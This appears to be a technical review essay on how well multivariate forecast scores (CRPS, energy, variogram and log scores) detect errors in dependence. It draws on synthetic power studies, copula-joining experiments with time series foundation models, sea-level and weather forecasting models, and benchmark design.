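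The CRPS's power of 0.08 is what a score that cannot detect the error would get in this table. The marginals are identical, so the true μ is zero and the true power is 0.05, the false-alarm rate. The reported power is higher because the estimate of μ from 1,000 trials is slightly off and the table reports the best result over many ensemble sizes. If μ is zero, the best of ten such power estimates averages about 0.085. When Marcotte and colleagues raised the false-alarm rate, power also rose in the regions where it was low, as it would for a purely random score.

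The same floor applies to the other columns. The energy score's 0.11 for paired correlations and the variogram score's 0.11 for extra equal correlations are barely above it.

For normal forecasts, the Dawid–Sebastiani score ranks forecasts exactly as the log score does, so with exact means and covariances it would also reach 0.80. It drops to 0.52 or less because the covariance matrix has to be estimated from sample paths. In another test, the true distribution had two clusters of outcomes, and the forecast was a single normal distribution with the same means and covariances. The Dawid–Sebastiani score fell to 0.07 in that test, and the energy score reached only 0.09 to 0.10, although it is strictly proper.

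The alternating pattern is the equal pattern with the sign of every second value reversed. Reversing signs leaves the distances between paths unchanged, so the energy score should do equally well on both patterns, and its results differ by no more than 0.02. When the correlations are extra, the variogram score's result rises from 0.11 on the equal pattern to 0.32 on the alternating one. Adding the same random amount to every value in a path produces equal correlations, but the variogram score uses only the differences between values, which the shared amount doesn't change. The score can detect only that the variance of the values' separate parts is slightly too small, by about 0.05% when d is 4,096. With alternating signs, the shared amount raises half the values and lowers the other half, which changes the differences between them.

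When values are correlated only in pairs, the many uncorrelated pairs also add noise to the variogram score. With 16 values, only 8 of the 120 pairs are correlated, and with 4,096 values, only 2,048 of 8.4 million are. *STIPP* (2026), a paper on weather forecasts for stations in the French Alps, describes the same problem with weakly correlated quantities and therefore computes the score only over small groups of neighbouring stations. This works if the evaluator knows in advance where the dependence is likely to be.

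Marcotte and colleagues did not test CRPS-Sum, but its power can be calculated from the formula for normal totals. If the scores are computed exactly, its power to detect a forecast that omits equal positive correlations is about 0.6 with 16 values and about 0.75 with 4,096. That is far better than the energy score and close to the log score, because these correlations all increase the variance of the total. CRPS-Sum has almost no power for the alternating and paired patterns. Simple scores can therefore detect small correlations in 30 windows, but only if they are computed on a summary that those correlations change.

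### Windows, samples and dimension

More test windows always increase a score's power. By the formula, a score with a power of 0.5 at 30 windows needs about 70 to reach 0.8. A score that starts at 0.2 needs about 290, and one that starts at 0.1 needs about 1,400. The energy and variogram scores would often need hundreds or thousands of windows to detect missing equal correlations as often as the log score does.

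These numbers hold if the windows are independent. Knüppel and colleagues found that their calibration tests had slightly less power for four-step forecasts than for one-step forecasts, which they attribute partly to overlap.

Using more sample paths removes noise from the score estimate but not the random variation in the outcomes. The energy score depends heavily on the number of paths. For missing equal correlations, it reached a power of 0.5 only with 16 values and at least 8,192 paths, and a power of 0.2 only with at most 64 values and at least 512 paths. The variogram score reached 0.2 with up to 128 values at every ensemble size, so it is the safer choice for an evaluator with 100 paths.

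CRPS and the energy score matched the log score at detecting wrong means with up to 32 values and at least 1,024 paths. With fewer paths than values, their power fell below 0.2 even for wrong means, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score doesn't exist. Estimating CRPS and the energy score with less computation reduces power only slightly, so it usually makes sense to spend the computing time on more paths.

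### The solar test

To test the scores on something more realistic than the synthetic distributions, Marcotte and colleagues also used the problem of the solar manager who chooses which plants to run and how much electricity to promise. They trained TACTiS, a transformer that models marginals and copula separately, on solar production at ten-minute intervals and treated its 12-hour forecast as the truth. This gave d = 9,864, with n = 30 and m = 100.

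The forecast was changed in three ways. The first change shuffled each variable's values across the paths, which removed all correlations. The second multiplied every value by 1.05, and the third added 0.05 to every value. The average value was about 3.

| Change to the forecast | Loss of profit | CRPS | Energy | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations broken | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
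| 0.05 added | 5.1% | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

(The paper's appendix gives lower powers for the multiplied forecast, 0.37 for CRPS and 0.30 for the other two, and 0.10 for the energy score in the last row. The two sets of results agree on broken correlations.)

The variogram score does not change when all forecast values shift by the same amount, so it missed the added constant, the error that cost the manager the most. Only the log score detected all three errors, with a power of essentially 1 each time.

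The energy and variogram scores detected the broken correlations every time, even with a hundred times more values than paths. This seems to contradict the synthetic results, but the error here is much larger. Shuffling the solar forecast removes every correlation between neighbouring plants and between successive ten-minute steps, and many of those correlations are strong. Extrapolating from the synthetic tests, if every pair among 9,864 values had the same correlation, the smallest that the log score could detect would be about 0.0005.

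The reported powers of the log score imply that its μ/σ was about 35 for the broken solar correlations, against 0.454 in the synthetic tests, so a single window would have been more than enough to detect the error. In a synthetic test with 16 values and 4,096 paths, Marcotte and colleagues increased the missing correlation step by step, and every score except CRPS eventually reached perfect power. The Dawid–Sebastiani and variogram scores reached it well before the energy score.

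Results on two further datasets are less encouraging. On air pollution data (d = 12,960), breaking the correlations gave a log score ratio of about 7, but the energy score had a power of only 0.34 and the variogram score 0.30. On electricity data (d = 8,880), the ratio was about 23, and the power was 0.35 for the energy score and 0.71 for the variogram score. On either dataset, the energy score would need about 120 windows to reach a power of 0.8, while the log score detects the same errors in one window.

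These powers are probably too high as well. Drawing independent ensembles for every trial would have taken too much computing time, so Marcotte and colleagues took each of 100 paths in turn as the outcome and built both forecasts from the others. Reusing the same paths leaves out much of the sampling noise.

I think the solar result contradicts the strongest version of the pessimistic claim, because 30 windows and 100 paths can be enough to detect missing dependence if that dependence is strong and widespread. But the energy and variogram scores are still poor substitutes for the log score, and nobody can tell from a dataset's dimensions alone whether it will behave like the solar data or the air pollution data.

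### Is the log score a fair yardstick?

Every error is sized so that the log score's detection rate is 0.80, which favours the log score. The log score also uses the exact densities, while the other scores use samples. The Dawid–Sebastiani results show that this second advantage alone can account for a large part of a gap in detection rates.

A more serious objection is that errors the log score detects equally well may not be equally important. In the solar test, the log score's ratio was about six times as large for the broken correlations as for the added constant, yet the constant reduced profit by more than twice as much. In the paired test with 4,096 values, the missing correlation of 0.02 changes the variance of the total by 2% and the spread of the difference within a pair by 1%. Few decisions depend on errors that small, so missing them hardly matters.

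In the equal-correlation test, by contrast, the energy and variogram scores usually fail to detect serious errors. The correlation is only 0.0012, but it applies to all 8.4 million pairs, which makes the variance of the total about six times what the independent forecast implies. An operator who used that forecast to set a reserve for the total would run short about 25% of the time instead of 5%. With 16 values and a correlation of 0.21, the reserve would run short 21% of the time.

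Using the log score to size the errors also can't explain the differences within a column. The energy score had a power of about 0.8 for wrong means and less than 0.3 for wrong correlations, though both errors were sized in the same way. When Marcotte and colleagues resized the errors to give the log score a different power, all the scores did better or worse, but each still did relatively well in the same conditions. The result for CRPS is the same for any error size.

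The number of windows accounts for much of the apparent conflict with Ziel and Berk, who found that the energy score detects wrong correlations well. Their comparison of equally unlikely forecasts used 256 outcomes, and a score with a power of 0.24 at 30 windows has a power of about 0.86 at 256. Their forecasts also had only two components and 8,192 paths, and Marcotte and colleagues would expect the energy score to do comparatively well under those conditions.

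### Benchmarks then and now

Marcotte and colleagues compared their results with how researchers were then testing multivariate forecasting models. Each forecast on the six usual datasets contained between 240 and 60,000 values. The taxi dataset had 57 test windows, and the others had only five or seven. The studies drew between 100 and 1,000 paths. The electricity data covered 5,790 time points, enough for many more than the seven windows used.

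The next table applies the power formula to these numbers. The middle column is for the log score, with an error the same size as in the synthetic tests. The last column is for a score with a power of 0.24 at 30 windows, such as the variogram score when equal correlations are missing. The normal approximation is rough for the smallest numbers of windows.

| Test windows | Log score | Score with power 0.24 at 30 windows |
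|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 57 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 186 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

With seven windows, even the log score would miss such an error two times out of three.

Benchmarks have since become much larger, mostly by adding datasets. GIFT-Eval (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for time series foundation models, has 97 forecasting tasks and tests each on the last 10% of every series, in non-overlapping windows. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists 20 windows for its electricity data, nearly three times the old seven, but only three for the longest hourly forecasts of transformer temperature. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 20 windows for tasks with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for tasks with 10 to 2,000 series, and one for tasks with more.

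The benchmark with the most windows is TIME (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Its 98 tasks have between 1 and 186 windows each. Of these tasks, 29 have at least the 30 windows that Marcotte and colleagues assumed, and 44 have seven or fewer. One supply-chain task has 12 windows for forecasts of 1,530 values each (51 variables over 30 days).

A benchmark can partly make up for short test periods by pooling many series and tasks. Shchur and colleagues resample their 100 tasks 1,000 times to get confidence intervals for the difference between two models. These intervals show whether an advantage is likely to hold on a different selection of tasks. But series that cover the same period often move together, so 1,000 series with three windows each provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent windows.

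GIFT-Eval and TIME use CRPS for each variable and time step. GIFT-Eval approximates it with quantile loss at nine levels, and fev-bench uses a scaled quantile loss at the same nine levels. Adding windows does not help these scores detect wrong dependence. When a forecast has the right marginals but the wrong dependence, their power is 0.05 with either one window or 186.

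## Tests that change only the dependence in real forecasts

Marcotte and colleagues could calculate power because they chose the true distribution. With real data nobody knows the true dependence, but researchers can measure how strongly a score responds to changes in a forecast's dependence. They keep every marginal fixed, change only how the sampled values combine into paths, and score all the versions on the same outcomes. Because the marginals are fixed, average CRPS is the same for every version, as the shuffling control showed, and any change in another score comes from the dependence.

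*WIRED* (Vercellino, 2026) describes software of the same name that forecasts each series separately and then links the forecasts through a copula. In 360 simulated cases with four series each, replacing the copula with independent sampling from the same marginals left CRPS at 0.0065 but worsened the energy score by 1.2% and the variogram score by 19%. Judging by the reported uncertainty, detecting the difference would take about 30 cases with the energy score and 15 with the variogram score, so the gap in power is much smaller than the gap in percentages. In the quarter of cases where the series were independent, the copula made almost no difference to either score.

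The same simulations show why the marginals have to stay fixed. A simpler model with no dependence sampled each series separately from its own past changes, yet it had a slightly better average variogram score than the full WIRED model (0.0092 against 0.0096) and a better CRPS. Anyone comparing only these two models might have concluded that dependence didn't matter.

### Rejoining the forecasts of three foundation models

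Choi and colleagues applied the method to Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 multivariate tasks from fev-bench, with about 220 forecasts per model. All three models output nine quantiles for each variable and time step. The researchers converted each set of quantiles into a fixed list of 10, 50 or 100 values, using an extrapolation rule for the tails. Every version of a forecast used the same lists.

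Joining the values into paths requires an order for each step's list. Suppose the values are 1, 5 and 9 at the first step and 2, 6 and 10 at the second. If three past episodes had the ranks (3, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 3), the paths become (9, 6), (1, 2) and (5, 10). Copying historical ranks this way is called the Schaake shuffle. In the other joined versions, the ranks came from correlated normal draws, which gives a Gaussian copula. For dependence over time, the correlation between two values k steps apart was ρ^k, with ρ estimated from each series' history. For dependence between variables, the correlation was the one between their past values at the same time.

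The next table gives the average improvement over independent joining with 100 paths. Choi and colleagues computed one variogram score from pairs of time steps within a variable and another from pairs of variables at the same time step. The last two columns are for CRPS applied to the mean and the maximum of all values in the forecast.

| Values joined | Variogram, over time | Variogram, between variables | Energy | Overall mean | Overall maximum |
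|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 21.6% | 0.0% | 2.65% | 10.3% | 24.6% |
| Between variables | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.02% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Both | 21.6% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 6.6% | 26.1% |
| By historical ranks | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 21.3% |

The zeros are expected because joining over time leaves different variables independent at any one time step, so it does not change the score for those pairs. The two variogram gains were nearly as large with 10 paths, at 19.6% and 4.2%. They also persisted when the researchers drew new paths from the copulas instead of reordering fixed values.

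All three models use the history of every variable to forecast each one, but joining the marginal forecasts was still necessary. The shared history improves each marginal forecast without specifying how the remaining errors move together.

### Why joining the variables hardly changed the energy score

The energy score improved by 2.65% in one case and by 0.02% in the other. Much of this difference follows from the approximation in the energy score section, in which the penalty is the sum of squared errors in the covariance matrix divided by 8T², where T is the total variance.

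Suppose a forecast has D variables and H time steps, all with variance 1, so T = DH. Joining over time corrects the H(H − 1) entries that link different time steps, once for each of the D variables. Joining between variables corrects D(D − 1) entries for each of the H time steps. If r² is the average squared correlation in the corrected entries, the gains are roughly

over time: r²(1 − 1/H) / (8D)

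between variables: r²(1 − 1/D) / (8H)

The energy score therefore becomes less sensitive to dependence over time as the number of variables grows, and less sensitive to dependence between variables as the number of time steps grows. In one task with seven variables and 168 hourly steps, even with perfect correlations, joining over time could improve the energy score by only about 1.8%, and joining between variables by only 0.06%. The variogram scores avoid this loss of sensitivity because each uses only one kind of pair.

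Averaged over the 14 tasks, these ceilings are about 2.5% and 0.55%. The observed gain over time slightly exceeds its ceiling, probably because the formula assumes all variables are equally uncertain. If one variable is much more uncertain than the rest, the effective number of variables is smaller. But the gain between variables is far below its ceiling, so dilution is only part of the explanation.

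The imposed correlations were probably also inaccurate. If the true correlation is r and the forecast uses s instead of 0, the squared error changes from r² to (r − s)², which is an improvement only if s lies between 0 and 2r. Past correlations can easily be more than twice as strong as the correlations between forecast errors, because they include shared trends and cycles that the models already predict. Joining between variables worsened the energy score on 5 of the 14 tasks and the matching variogram score on 3.

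By the same rule, scoring better than an independent forecast does not show that a forecast has the correct dependence. If the true correlation is 0.45, a forecast that uses 0.8 still beats one that uses 0. Choi and colleagues accordingly do not claim to have recovered the true copula.

Joining across both time and variables also links different variables at different times. The method calculates the correlations for these links by multiplying the correlation over time by the correlation between variables. If the correlations are right, these links add substantially to the gain. For seven variables with pairwise correlations of 0.5, 24 steps and ρ = 0.8, the formula gives gains of 0.2% from joining over time, 0.1% from joining between variables and 0.7% from both. But in the experiment, joining both ways did no better on the energy score than joining over time alone. This suggests that multiplying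 the two correlations poorly described how one variable's errors relate to another's at a later time.

### How much detail the scores picked up

Most of the gain over time needed no estimation at all. Choi and colleagues replaced the estimated ρ with the same fixed number for every task:

| ρ | Variogram, over time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from history | 21.5% | 2.64% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 0.92% |
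| 0.9 | 20.3% | 2.42% |
| 0.99 | 14.6% | 2.59% |

The variogram score was clearly better with 0.9 than with 0.99, while the energy score was slightly better with 0.99. The difference between the results for 0.9 and the estimated value could be due to chance. Assuming only that high values tend to follow high values therefore gives nearly all of this improvement, and a more elaborate model of dependence should have to beat that baseline rather than independence.

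For dependence between variables, the specific correlations mattered more. One control gave every pair of variables the same correlation, equal to the historical average. Another kept the historical correlations but assigned them to the variables at random. Based on the reported differences, the equal correlations improved the variogram score less than a fifth as much as the historical correlations did, and the randomly assigned correlations less than a tenth as much. The historical correlations did better than either control on 12 of the 14 tasks.

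The energy score and the variogram score weigh dependence and uncertainty differently. The researchers compared ten independently joined paths with a single path made of the median forecasts, which expresses no uncertainty. The ten paths had a better energy score on all 14 tasks, but the single path had a better variogram score over time on 6 of them. Independent paths exaggerate the changes from one step to the next, and on some tasks the variogram score penalized this more than omitting the uncertainty.

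Gains on these scores did not extend to every summary. On daily air quality data, joining both ways nearly doubled the CRPS of the overall mean. That task had only three forecasts per model, but including it lowered the 14-task average in the table to 6.6%, from about 15% without it.

### Sea level at eight tide gauges

The models in that study produced no paths of their own. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, tested a diffusion model that does. It forecasts weekly sea level 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead at eight tide gauges, from Eastport in Maine to Key West in Florida. It generates the values for all eight gauges together, so it learns the dependence between them from data. They trained it on data from 1993 to 2018 and tested it on 184 starting weeks from 2022 to 2025, with 500 paths for each week.

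Howard and Barnes compared the forecasts with climatology, meaning 500 values drawn from the same calendar week in the training years. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's score is better than climatology's. The model had positive CRPS skill but negative variogram skill at every lead time. Its energy skill was positive at short leads. For 8 and 12 weeks, they describe it as slightly negative and not significant in the text, but as positive in a figure caption. Either way, the energy score did not clearly detect the problem that the variogram score detected.

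To isolate the dependence, Howard and Barnes shuffled the values in both the forecast and climatology independently at each gauge, then measured how much skill each lost. The forecast lost little skill on the energy score, only slightly more than climatology did, but it lost much more than climatology on the variogram score. They conclude that the model learned a real dependence structure, but a worse one than drawing past weeks at random would give.

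The worst results came from Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. Howard and Barnes suggest that the model made this correlation too strong. But at 0.98 the variogram score is extremely sensitive to errors in either direction. A forecast correlation of 0.90 would more than double the pair's expected score, so a bad score does not show whether the forecast correlation was too high or too low.

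### Could the spread be wrong instead?

Wrong marginals alone can worsen the variogram score, as the too-wide forecast in the running example showed. Suppose sea levels at two gauges are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and a forecast predicts 20% of the variance at each gauge and has the right correlation for the remaining errors. The table shows the forecast's skill for three choices of spread.

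| Forecast standard deviations | CRPS skill | Variogram skill |
|---|---|---|
| 30% too small | 8.2% | −6.3% |
| Correct | 10.6% | 2.8% |
| 30% too large | 8.8% | −4.9% |

A moderate error in the spread is therefore enough to produce the pattern that Howard and Barnes found, with no error in the correlation.

Their shuffling results also suggest that the marginals contribute to the forecast's deficit against climatology. In an invented example where lower scores are better, climatology scores 1.0 before shuffling and 1.5 after, and the forecast scores 1.1 before. If shuffling worsens the forecast's score by more than climatology's, the forecast must score above 1.6 afterwards, and so trails climatology by more than it did before. Both shuffled ensembles treat the gauges as independent and differ only in their marginals, so something in the model's marginals must have contributed to its original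 deficit, which its dependence was reducing.

Too much forecast spread could explain both results, because it makes the differences between gauges too large and shuffling makes them even larger. Errors in the forecast means that vary from gauge to gauge could also explain the results. Comparing the spread with the actual errors at each gauge would help to separate these explanations.

Some of the positive CRPS skill may also have come from an overall rise in sea level, which the variogram score does not detect. The preprocessing that Howard and Barnes describe subtracts seasonal averages for 1993 to 2018 but does not remove a long-term trend. If sea level had risen by the test years, a model that takes the current level as input could beat the old climatology by forecasting higher values everywhere.

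### The Lorenz-96 experiments

Howard and Barnes tested whether more data would help by training diffusion models on simulations from Lorenz-96, a standard toy model of the atmosphere. Lorenz-96 is chaotic and has 40 variables arranged in a circle, each influencing its neighbours. The simulations were equivalent to between 0.7 and 170 years of weather, and the longest was about twice the length of the main global weather record.

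For forecasts five days ahead, more data improved both CRPS skill and variogram skill, but CRPS skill was always higher. For forecasts ten days ahead, CRPS skill kept improving while variogram skill stayed near zero. A simple linear regression with correlated errors showed the same pattern. The researchers infer that the learned distribution has a structural fault that more data doesn't fix.

But CRPS skill would often be higher than variogram skill even for a correct forecast. The variogram score uses only the size of a difference, not its sign, so a slightly informative forecast improves it very little. For two normal quantities, a correct forecast that predicts 20% of the variance has a CRPS skill of 10.6% and a variogram skill of 2.8%, as in the middle row above. At 50% of the variance the skills are 29% and 18%, and they become similar only at about 90% (68% and 70%). A gap between the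 two skills that persists as the data grow may therefore mean only that much of the outcome is unpredictable.

This also complicates their last experiment, which compared three kinds of forecast five days ahead by dividing variogram skill by CRPS skill. An ensemble that ran the true equations from almost exact starting values had a ratio of 1.02. The ratio was 0.91 with larger starting errors, chosen so that the ensemble's spread matched the diffusion model's. The diffusion model's ratio was 0.75. A neural network that makes one forecast per starting value, run from many perturbed starting values, had ratios between 0.42 and 0.58.

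Howard and Barnes conclude that the fault lies in learned models, not in ensembles of chaotic systems in general. However, a correct normal forecast that predicts about 60% of the variance would also have a ratio near 0.75, so the ratio reflects accuracy as well as dependence. Giving the two ensembles the same spread does not make them equally accurate, because one uses the true equations and the other uses a learned model. Their conclusion has other support, since they cite work in which AI weather models distorted covariances badly enough to destabilise a system that combined the models with observations. But the ratios do not isolate the effect of dependence, which comparing each ensemble with a shuffled copy of itself would do.

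### Replacing the learned correlations

*Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (Yi and Seo, 2026) presents CLARA, a model that forecasts temperature, wind speed, humidity and two measures of air pressure at each weather station, from 1 to 48 hours ahead. CLARA outputs a joint normal distribution, so Yi and Seo could use the log score as well as the energy and variogram scores. The distribution covers the five variables at one station and one time, so the study does not test dependence between stations or over time.

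These tests kept each forecast's means and variances and replaced only its correlations. At 96 South Korean stations, over six test seasons, setting the correlations to zero worsened the log score by 2.3 to 4.6 nats, depending on the lead time, but worsened the energy score by only 0.1% to 0.8%. Using one fixed correlation matrix per lead time, estimated from past errors, worsened the log score by 0.38 to 1.46 nats and changed the energy score by at most 0.15%.

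Most of the loss in log score probably comes from one pair of variables, pressure at the station and pressure adjusted to sea level, which carry almost the same information. By the formula used for the running example, ignoring a correlation of 0.995 in a single pair would account for 2.3 nats. The log score's penalty grows without limit as the ignored correlation approaches 1, but the energy score's penalty is bounded. With five equally uncertain variables, ignoring one perfect correlation worsens the energy score by only about 1%, by the approximation.

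The error is obvious in the difference between the two pressures. Without the correlations, the forecast standard deviation of that difference was 9 times as large one hour ahead and 32 times as large 48 hours ahead. Even the fixed matrix worsened the CRPS of the difference by 11% to 25%.

The variogram score also uses differences, but it was not sensitive to this one. When Yi and Seo retrained the model with a better representation of the two pressures, the CRPS of the pressure difference fell by 49% and the log score improved by 1.8 nats, but the variogram score improved by only 0.37%. They had first divided station pressure by about 16 hPa and sea-level pressure by about 8 hPa. Putting variables on a common scale is usually sensible, but here it obscured the strongest relationship in the data, because the raw difference between the pressures is nearly constant and the scaled difference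 is not. The score also includes nine other pairs of variables.

A further control swapped correlation matrices between forecasts. Using another station's matrix from the same time worsened the CRPS of the pressure difference by 7% to 15%, while using the same station's matrix from another date worsened it by no more than 1.6%. The model had therefore learned mostly how dependence differs between stations, and much less about how it changes from day to day.

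On electricity data from three US grid operators, however, a fixed matrix for each lead time usually matched or beat learned correlations on the log score.

### Better scores and better decisions

Yi and Seo also forecast the probability of unusually hot and unusually dry conditions occurring together, which happened in about 0.5% of cases. At lead times of 6 to 48 hours, setting the correlations to zero improved the Brier score of these forecasts by 3% to 4%, even though it worsened the log score by several nats.

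One possible reason is that two errors offset each other. Heat and dryness tend to occur together, so including their correlation raises the forecast probability that both will occur at once. If the marginals already make extremes too likely, this joint probability may be too high, and treating the variables as independent lowers it. A fire service that relied on these forecasts might do better with the wrong dependence until someone corrected the marginals.

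Fixing the marginals shows which scores respond to dependence, but the true copula may not be the best way to join imperfect marginals for a particular decision. Choi and colleagues also caution that their gains do not establish better decisions. Testing whether decisions improve requires making the decision with each version of the forecast and measuring the outcome, as Marcotte and colleagues did with the solar manager's profit.

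## Models trained and ranked on marginal scores

Many time series foundation models output quantiles for each time step, and benchmarks rank them by quantile loss or CRPS. *Zeus* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical model, which outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for every time step and learns them by minimising quantile loss. The paper tests the model on GIFT-Eval, which scores quantile loss at the same nine levels. Neither the training loss nor the test score depends on how values at different time steps vary together.

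*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists the training losses of 18 foundation models. Six use squared error, six use quantile loss, and the others use a likelihood, cross-entropy or a related objective. None of these losses scores several series together, but some do respond to dependence over time. The original Chronos learned to predict each value from the values before it, and the log scores of such predictions add up to the log score of the whole path. Models that output all their quantiles at once have no term in their loss for dependence over time.

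### What a marginal ranking establishes

If model A has a significantly lower quantile loss than model B on fev-bench, then A's quantiles for single time steps and variables were better on average, for that mix of tasks and that weighting. A may not be better at forecasting weekly totals, daily peaks or when a tank will overflow, because those forecasts also depend on how someone joins A's quantiles into paths, which the benchmark does not test.

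*PathFM* introduces a benchmark, fps-bench, that makes this visible. It uses 94 of the 100 fev-bench tasks and six scores:

- the energy score of the path
- the energy score of its step-to-step changes
- the variogram score over time
- the CRPS of the total
- the CRPS of the maximum
- the CRPS of the time at which the series first exceeds its recent peak

The overall path skill is the average improvement over a forecast that repeats the last season.

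TimesFM-3 has the best quantiles of the models tested. Its path skill was 54.5% when an AR(1) copula joined those quantiles across time steps, with the correlation between two steps fading as ρ^k with their distance k. Its skill was at most 49.2% with independent steps and 46.7% when every step of a path had the same rank. Chronos-2 has slightly worse quantiles, but its skill reached 52.7% with the AR(1) copula. The order of the two models therefore depends on the choice of copula, which is not part of either model's forecast.

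The nine quantiles also don't describe the outer 10% on each side of the distribution, which matters for peaks. With independent steps, TimesFM-3 did better when its values stopped at the outermost quantiles, but with the AR(1) copula it did better when they extended beyond them.

### Which tasks need paths

Perez-Diaz and colleagues sort forecasting tasks into six kinds and work out what each requires.

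| Task | Example | Are correct marginals enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for each step | Furnace temperature, minute by minute | Yes |
| Band for the whole path | Processor load over 24 hours | Only for a cautious band |
| Probability of an event over the horizon | Five-day loss above a limit | No |
| Threshold crossing | When vibration first exceeds a safe level | No |
| Total over a window | Demand in a promotional week | Only for the mean |
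| Scenarios | Possible loads on a metro network | No |

Dependence between hours affects how often a whole path stays within its forecast intervals. If 24 hourly intervals each cover the outcome 95% of the time, all 24 do so on 95% of days under perfect dependence but on only 29% under independence. A forecaster can guarantee at least 95% coverage of the whole path without knowing the dependence by using 99.8% intervals for each hour, but these require quantiles near 0.1% and 99.9%, far outside the nine that most models provide.

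Dependence matters in threshold problems because high values tend to persist. In the running example, the independent forecast gives a 0.25% probability that both hours exceed their 95% quantiles, while the true probability is about 2.5%.

When Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend scores, they group window totals with single-step intervals and call per-step CRPS sufficient for both. This is correct for the expected total, but their own analysis of the task shows that the rest of the total's distribution also depends on how the time steps vary together.

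### Low CRPS and a high energy score

They also argue that if an ensemble has a low CRPS but a high energy score, its marginals are accurate and its temporal correlation is wrong. This holds if the marginals are exactly right, because any excess energy score must then come from the copula. But a high energy score is hard to recognise, because nobody knows what the true distribution would have scored on real data. Ignoring a correlation of 0.8 raises the score by only 2.9% in the running example, so a forecast with badly wrong dependence can easily have an energy score that looks normal.

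Even when two models have the same CRPS, a difference in their energy scores may not come from dependence. Take two forecasts for the running example that both have the right spread and correlation. The first has both means 0.3 too high. The second has one mean 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low. Each has a CRPS about 4.5% above the minimum CRPS, but the first has an energy score 4.2% above the minimum energy score and the second about 7%. That difference is roughly as large as the penalty for ignoring the correlation altogether.

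The fps-bench results show the opposite failure. The next table compares the quantile models TiRex-2, whose quantiles were joined independently, and Toto-2.0, whose quantiles were joined by the AR(1) copula. All numbers are improvements over the seasonal forecast, so higher is better.

| Score | TiRex-2, independent steps | Toto-2.0, AR(1) copula |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile loss on fev-bench | 45.5% | 44.4% |
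| Energy score | 46.6% | 45.7% |
| CRPS of the total | 46.7% | 50.2% |
| CRPS of the maximum | 37.1% | 42.4% |
| CRPS of the first crossing | 51.9% | 58.8% |

The energy score ranks the two models in the same order as quantile loss, even though TiRex-2's paths have no dependence over time and do worse on all three practical summaries. Shuffling each model's own paths is a safer way to find out what its dependence contributes.

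### What forecast collapse measures

Wan and colleagues describe a failure across series that can go unnoticed when each series is scored separately. They forecast the next hourly return of each of 1,000 US stocks as a single number. For each hour, they calculated the correlation across stocks between forecast and actual returns. A high correlation means that the model ranked the stocks well. The test does not measure the dependence in a joint forecast, because it does not involve the probability that two stocks fall together.

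A small transformer trained on squared error produced forecasts whose average correlation with returns was 0.046, and the forecasts varied across stocks only 2.7% as much as the returns did. Wan and colleagues call this combination forecast collapse. Training the same network to maximise the correlation raised the correlation to 0.124, but the forecasts varied 25 times as much as the returns. A loss that combined the two goals gave a correlation of 0.126 and forecasts that varied 1.8 times as much as the returns. For changes in trading volume, which are far easier to predict, the correlation was 0.530 with squared error and 0.538 with the combined loss.

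They explain part of the collapse with a theorem that two sets of forecasts can have the same error on each series but differ in how well they rank the series. In their two-stock example, each forecast has a correlation of 0.3 with its own stock's return. Changing the covariance between each forecast and the other stock's return from −0.25 to 0.25 lowers the expected ranking correlation from 0.371 to 0.032, while the squared error per stock stays at 1.40.

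Neither forecast in this example is close to the best available. Forecasting zero for both stocks would give a squared error of only 1.00. Scaling the forecasts down properly would reduce it to 0.91, and using both signals to forecast each stock would reduce it to 0.85. Squared error therefore rewards a model for using information from other series. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast with the lowest possible squared error ranks the stocks as well as the available information allows. Their experiment shows that using a marginal loss can lead to a poor choice among imperfect models. This is a practical problem, but a more limited one than for joint distributions, where a forecast can reach the lowest possible CRPS and still have the wrong copula.

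### FGN: joint structure from a marginal loss

A marginal loss does not have to produce bad dependence. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained Google DeepMind's weather model FGN on CRPS at each location separately, and its forecasts still had realistic weather patterns. FGN forecasts 84 quantities, such as temperature and wind at several heights, on a fine global grid. That comes to about 87 million numbers for each six-hour step, which it generates as follows:

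1. Draw 32 independent normal random numbers.
2. Feed them into normalisation layers throughout the neural network, where they change how the network scales and shifts its internal signals. The changes use the same weights at every location.
3. Run the network once on the two previous weather states to get the next state for the whole globe.
4. Feed that state back in, draw 32 new numbers and repeat.

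Each draw in effect produces a slightly different weather model and applies it everywhere. During training, FGN made two forecasts from each starting point. The loss was the CRPS estimated from each pair, averaged over locations and variables.

All the randomness in the 87 million outputs comes from 32 numbers, so the locations cannot all vary independently. Neighbouring places also tend to have similar weather, and the same network weights process their data, so a given draw tends to move their forecasts in the same direction. AIFS-CRPS, an earlier weather model, also adds noise through its normalisation layers, but the noise differs between locations, which introduces variation over very short distances.

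In the running example, let the noise inputs z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables. A model that outputs Y₁ = z₁ and Y₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ has the true joint distribution, while one that outputs Y₁ = z₁ and Y₂ = z₂ has none of the dependence. Both have an expected CRPS of 1.128, so training on CRPS does not favor either.

Now suppose there is only one random number, z, and each output is a multiple of it. The marginals are right only if each output is z or −z, so the correlation must be 1 or −1. This rules out independence, but it also rules out the true correlation of 0.8, and CRPS is still the same for 1 and −1. Limiting the noise removes some dependence structures, and the shared weights make some of the remaining ones easier to learn. Alet and colleagues offer a similar explanation for FGN but call it speculation.

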